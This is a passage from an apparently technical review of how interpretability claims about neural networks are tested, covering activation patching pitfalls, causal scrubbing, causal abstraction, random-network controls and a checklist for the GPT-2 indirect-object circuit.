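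### Patching through a dormant pathway

Even an intervention on the intact model can produce its effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for patches that copy only the part of a component's output vector that lies along one direction. Researchers use such patches because a component often carries several pieces of information, and each may have its own direction.

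Their toy network turns a number x into three internal values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose x is 1, and we patch from a run with x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two values. The internal values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. Replacing the third value, which normally determines the output, would also give 5, but this patch leaves that value unchanged.

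Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal that determines whether the name movers avoid the first or the second name, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They ran one search in the MLP block of layer 8, to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the two names' logits are equal on average.

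| What the patch copied | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without the part that the following weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP block removed almost half of the logit difference, even though patching the whole block slightly helped the right answer. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that the model ignores was removed, as one would expect if that part were activating a dormant part. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, and further experiments supported its role. So the same search method can find both a signal the model uses and one that patching largely creates.

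Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which some of them developed. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the follow-up test can reject a good direction. In the toy network, patching the third value gives 5, but the patch gives only 1.8 without the part of that direction that the output weights map to zero.

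This counterexample works only because the remaining vector has length less than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of patching requires, the output is 5 again. But the same is true of the dormant direction, because the output of a network with one output number depends on only one direction in its internal values. We therefore can't use the toy network to tell whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP's output can depend on up to 768 directions in its 3,072 internal values.

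Wu, Geiger and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP block made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually send the same signal, so one that moves the logit difference halfway matters even if it can't change the answer alone. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that this direction is part of the normal computation. As Méloux and colleagues note, the dispute is partly about goals. An explanation can help predict and control a model's outputs even if it misdescribes the usual pathway.

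Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. If Δ is the change in the state and w is the gradient of the output measure, then for small changes

effect of the whole state ≈ w · Δ = w · Δ₁ + w · Δ₂

where Δ₁ is the change along the direction and Δ₂ is the rest. The direction can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. By this approximation, the rest of the MLP block in the table contributes about −55 percentage points.

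A training objective that always rewards a larger effect will favour such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction this way in Qwen2.5-0.5B, just before the output, and on movie reviews it changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, and they found the same across fourteen models. They recommend comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state. This check is useful but incomplete, because the dormant direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

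Most circuit scores patch whole edges, so these results don't transfer directly. But learned masks and learned ablation constants are also trained on the output, and ablating most of a model can activate backup heads. A circuit can score well under any of these methods even if its computation hardly matters in a normal run.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A circuit is a simplified model, and researchers usually test it on prompts similar to those they used to find it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the test data differ more. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. The test was to predict the type of a closing bracket whose opening bracket was at least 10 positions earlier.

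They then simplified the attention head in the second layer in three ways. One version kept only the main directions of variation in the head's keys and queries, another replaced each key and query with the nearest of a limited set of typical values, and a third attended only to the highest-scoring position.

The simplified model with only four dimensions for the keys and queries made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On deeper nesting, the original was about 75% accurate, and a simplified version that attended to one position did slightly better. A simplification can therefore make a model look either worse or better at generalising than it is.

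Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained on Java code and tested on deeper nesting or on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps tended to be larger for predictions that require a precise rule, such as matching brackets, than for those with many local clues. These experiments simplified the inside of attention heads rather than removing edges, so they are only indirect evidence about circuits, but they are a good reason not to assume that a circuit with a high score on one set of sentence templates will match the model on other inputs.

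### Replacement models that compute differently

The risk is greater when researchers replace parts of a model with newly trained networks. Anthropic (2025) describes first identifying features, the interpretable building blocks of a model's computation, and then tracing how they interact in circuits. One way to get features is to train a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP block but has only a few features active at a time. Replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders gives a "replacement model" that is easier to read.

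Matching outputs doesn't guarantee that a replacement works the same way as the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps. He uses "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean that the replacement has the original's mechanism, which is a much stronger property than the faithfulness of a circuit's output.

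*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a failure in a small Boolean model whose mechanism is known. Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to several later layers, so the transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produces the same behaviour.

For example, suppose a model first computes p = a AND b, and then outputs p AND c. A replacement could have one feature that is active only when a, b and c are all 1. The two networks agree on all eight possible inputs. But suppose a is 0 and b and c are 1. If someone then sets p to 1, the model outputs 1. The replacement has no p to set, so it still predicts 0. Intervening on p reveals this difference, which testing more inputs would never do.

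Ordinary circuits avoid part of this problem because they keep the model's own weights. They can still compute an answer in an unusual way when most of their inputs are missing. The three-edge indirect-object circuit, which appears to count names, may be an example.

### Explanations of random networks

A method may also find a convincing explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many locations without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and cites work in which circuit discovery, causal abstraction and other methods produced explanations of networks with random weights.

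The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal signals. To test a probe, the researchers apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A low p means random networks rarely match the trained one. With twenty copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

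One test compared probes on the trained language model BERT with probes on 100 random copies of it. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already present in the token vectors and survives random processing, but a good probe score there isn't evidence that training created it.

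Applying the same control to circuits needs some care, because a faithfulness score is relative to the network's own response. A random network that can't do the task may still have a circuit that scores 1. Researchers should report the raw response m(G) − m(∅) and compare how many edges trained and random networks need for the same score. If the edge counts are similar, the circuit's small size isn't evidence of a learned mechanism. Comparing a circuit with random circuits in the same model, as Shi and colleagues did, doesn't show whether the search would also find a faithful circuit in a network that had learned nothing.

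Full randomisation is a weak control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising one block at a time or using partly trained versions of the model. These controls would help show whether a circuit depends on the particular behaviour or on general structure learned earlier in training.

### Causal scrubbing

To test an interpretation, researchers need an experiment whose outcome depends on what the account claims about each part. Chan and colleagues proposed one in 2022 under the name causal scrubbing. It starts from the idea that if a component computes only one piece of information, then its signals on any two prompts with the same value for that information should be interchangeable. The procedure is:

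1. Write the account as a graph of steps, and match each step to a part of the model.
2. For each part, work out which prompts give the corresponding step the same value.
3. Replace the part's signal with its signal on a randomly chosen prompt from that group. Work backwards through its inputs in the same way, and take signals that the account treats as irrelevant from any prompt.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance remains.

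Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads signal only whether the repeated name came first or second. Their output on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" should then be interchangeable with their output on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave", but not with their output on a prompt that names Bob first. If swapping the first two outputs harms performance, the heads must also be sending something else, perhaps the name itself.

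A faithfulness test with resampling is close to a special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis only divides edges into relevant and irrelevant ones, without specifying what the relevant ones carry. Causal scrubbing can therefore reject a wrong explanation of a circuit whose edges are right, which a faithfulness score can't do.

Passing the swap test is weaker evidence than failing it. An account that treats no two prompts as equivalent allows no swaps, so it passes perfectly and explains nothing. Researchers therefore need to consider both how much an account allows them to swap and how much performance survives. A flawed account can also pass because errors on different prompts cancel in the average, as they can in a faithfulness score. A correct account may fail because the swaps combine signals from many prompts and the mixture disrupts the model.

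### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the behaviour intact, while causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change it in a particular way. Researchers write their account of the behaviour as a small program with named variables and match each variable to a part of the network. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the activations of one variable's part from the second run into the first, and make the corresponding change in the program. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network and the program give the same output.

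In the three-input example above, this test distinguishes the original model from the one-feature replacement. The program predicts that copying p from an input with a = b = 1 will switch the output on whenever c is 1, and only the original model has a signal that behaves this way.

An IIA of 100% means that the program correctly predicts the network's behaviour under the interventions tested, but other programs may predict it equally well. Méloux and colleagues searched small networks trained on logic gates. After they excluded redundant versions, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and the network. Like the toy networks for circuit discovery, these are much simpler than language models, but nobody has shown that larger networks avoid the problem of multiple matches.

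What a score supports also depends on how variables are matched to signals. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to evaluating interpretability claims, reports a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues in which unrestricted nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect IIA even on randomly initialised models. A sufficiently flexible map can do the computation itself, so its success is weak evidence about the network. Using only linear maps reduces this risk, but the dispute over DAS shows that the risk remains.

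IIA also measures only whether the answer changes as predicted. If patching the whole state changes the answer, a learned patch with three times the effect gets the same score. Researchers should therefore also report the size of the effect, for the same reason that accuracy alone is a poor measure of a circuit.

Labels for individual heads need similar tests. Mechanistic Validity distinguishes the claim that a head belongs to a circuit from the claim that it is a name mover. Removing the head can support the first claim, but the second also requires evidence that its weights could copy names and that it does the same thing on other prompts. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that a head's role isn't established even when the behaviour depends on the head, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring it reverses the damage from ablation.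 A claim about the role also needs an intervention matched to that role.

### Standards proposed in 2026

Several papers from 2026 try to turn these distinctions into reporting rules. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies evidence by the kind of causal question it can answer. Ablating a circuit shows the average effect of that intervention on the prompts tested. In their view, this alone doesn't establish a unique location for the behaviour, or what would have happened on a particular prompt under an intervention nobody ran. They want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating and which rival explanations their evidence can't distinguish.

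Lin and Liu (2026), whose slogan in *Position* is "Validation is not identification", make the related demand that researchers list the assumptions connecting a good score to a causal claim and test at least one. For activation patching, the assumptions are that the circuit includes every causal route, that patching doesn't activate dormant ones, and that the output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

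They support this with an audit of ten papers, none of which had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a metric such as faithfulness as causal support without distinguishing the two. The sample is small and they chose it deliberately, so it can't show how common the problem is. Their larger audit of 30 papers used only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show what the main texts disclose. They also classify the 2022 indirect-object paper as having no test that could falsify its claim. That seems too harsh, since Wang and colleagues ran and published completeness tests that counted against their own circuit.

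*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends repeating an analysis with several random seeds and reporting which findings survive. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) asks researchers to publish each claim as a machine-readable set of nodes, edges, interventions and results, so that others can recompute the scores. It also asks them to test confirmed claims on data outside the original distribution. These practices would make mistakes easier to find, but they wouldn't determine which of two equally good explanations is correct.

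### What faithfulness does well

Faithfulness is still a useful metric because it needs only a model, a set of prompts and an output measure, so researchers can compute it when nobody knows the true circuit. Comparing a new circuit with one found by hand requires trusting the older circuit. Even if the older circuit is correct, the comparison can be misleading, because a new circuit can contain most of the right components and still fail at the task.

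A faithfulness test can also refute a proposed circuit. If the retained edges don't reproduce the behaviour under any reasonable ablation, the circuit leaves out something necessary, and there is little point in interpreting it, however convincing the explanation of its heads. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can refute mechanistic claims too, so Mechanistic Validity's *D01 — Circuit Faithfulness* overstates the case when it calls such claims unfalsifiable without a faithfulness test.

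The score also generally improves as a circuit grows, though it can overshoot and is erratic on some single prompts. These properties make it well suited to searching for circuits and rejecting bad ones, and it takes little enough compute to calculate thousands of times.

### Checks for a published circuit

The following checks start with the claim a faithfulness score directly tests and move to claims that need more evidence. The 2022 indirect-object circuit is a good example because many researchers have retested it.

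1. Does the paper state the task, output measure, ablation and circuit size? The 2022 circuit passes, with one gap: the claim was about connections between heads, but the ablation tested whole heads.
2. Is the circuit sufficient on average? It passes, although the score depends on the ablation. In Geng and colleagues' version with 963 edges, the circuit gave the model's answer 99% of the time on held-out prompts.
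3. Does it match the model on individual prompts? It fails, as both Miller and colleagues' retest and the search for worst-case prompts showed.
4. Does it beat suitable controls? It passes against random circuits, including much larger ones. None of the retests applied the same search to random networks, so it hasn't faced that control.
5. Does the model depend on the circuit, and on nothing outside it? The result is mixed. Removing the circuit does more damage than removing random ones, but the circuit failed the hardest completeness test.
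6. Do all the prompts share one mechanism? This is doubtful. In GPT-2 small, circuits traced on single prompts divide by the order of the names, although one circuit can handle both orders. The retests didn't split the hand-found circuit in this way.
7. Have researchers looked for rival circuits? Yes, and they found accurate ones with little overlap, but nobody has shown that the model normally uses them.
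8. Does the interpretation predict the results of interventions? It passes for one step. Patching along the learned direction in the residual stream made the model choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. This direction had a larger effect than the whole state, so training may have exaggerated it. A direction calculated from the name movers' attention, without training on the output, still reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, which is better evidence that they use the position signal. None of the retests scrubbed the full three-step algorithm.
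9. Does the account hold on unfamiliar data? The hand-found circuit has barely faced this check, because most of the retests used the original sentence templates or close variants. Automatically found circuits for names and for letter labels didn't transfer to each other, which suggests that the account may not extend far.
10. Does the wording of the claim match the tests it has passed? The evidence supports saying that these 26 heads, with the MLP blocks left in place, are enough on average for GPT-2 small to prefer the right name on these templates. It also supports the position signal as one step in the process. Calling this "the" circuit for indirect objects would require better results on checks 5 to 7, and the complete three-step algorithm still needs the tests in checks 8 and 9. Mechanistic Validity reaches a similar judgement, rating the evidence for the heads as strong and the evidence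 for the algorithm as moderate. It rates the evidence that the heads' task is specifically identifying indirect objects as weak, because they might do something more general, such as working out whom a sentence refers to.
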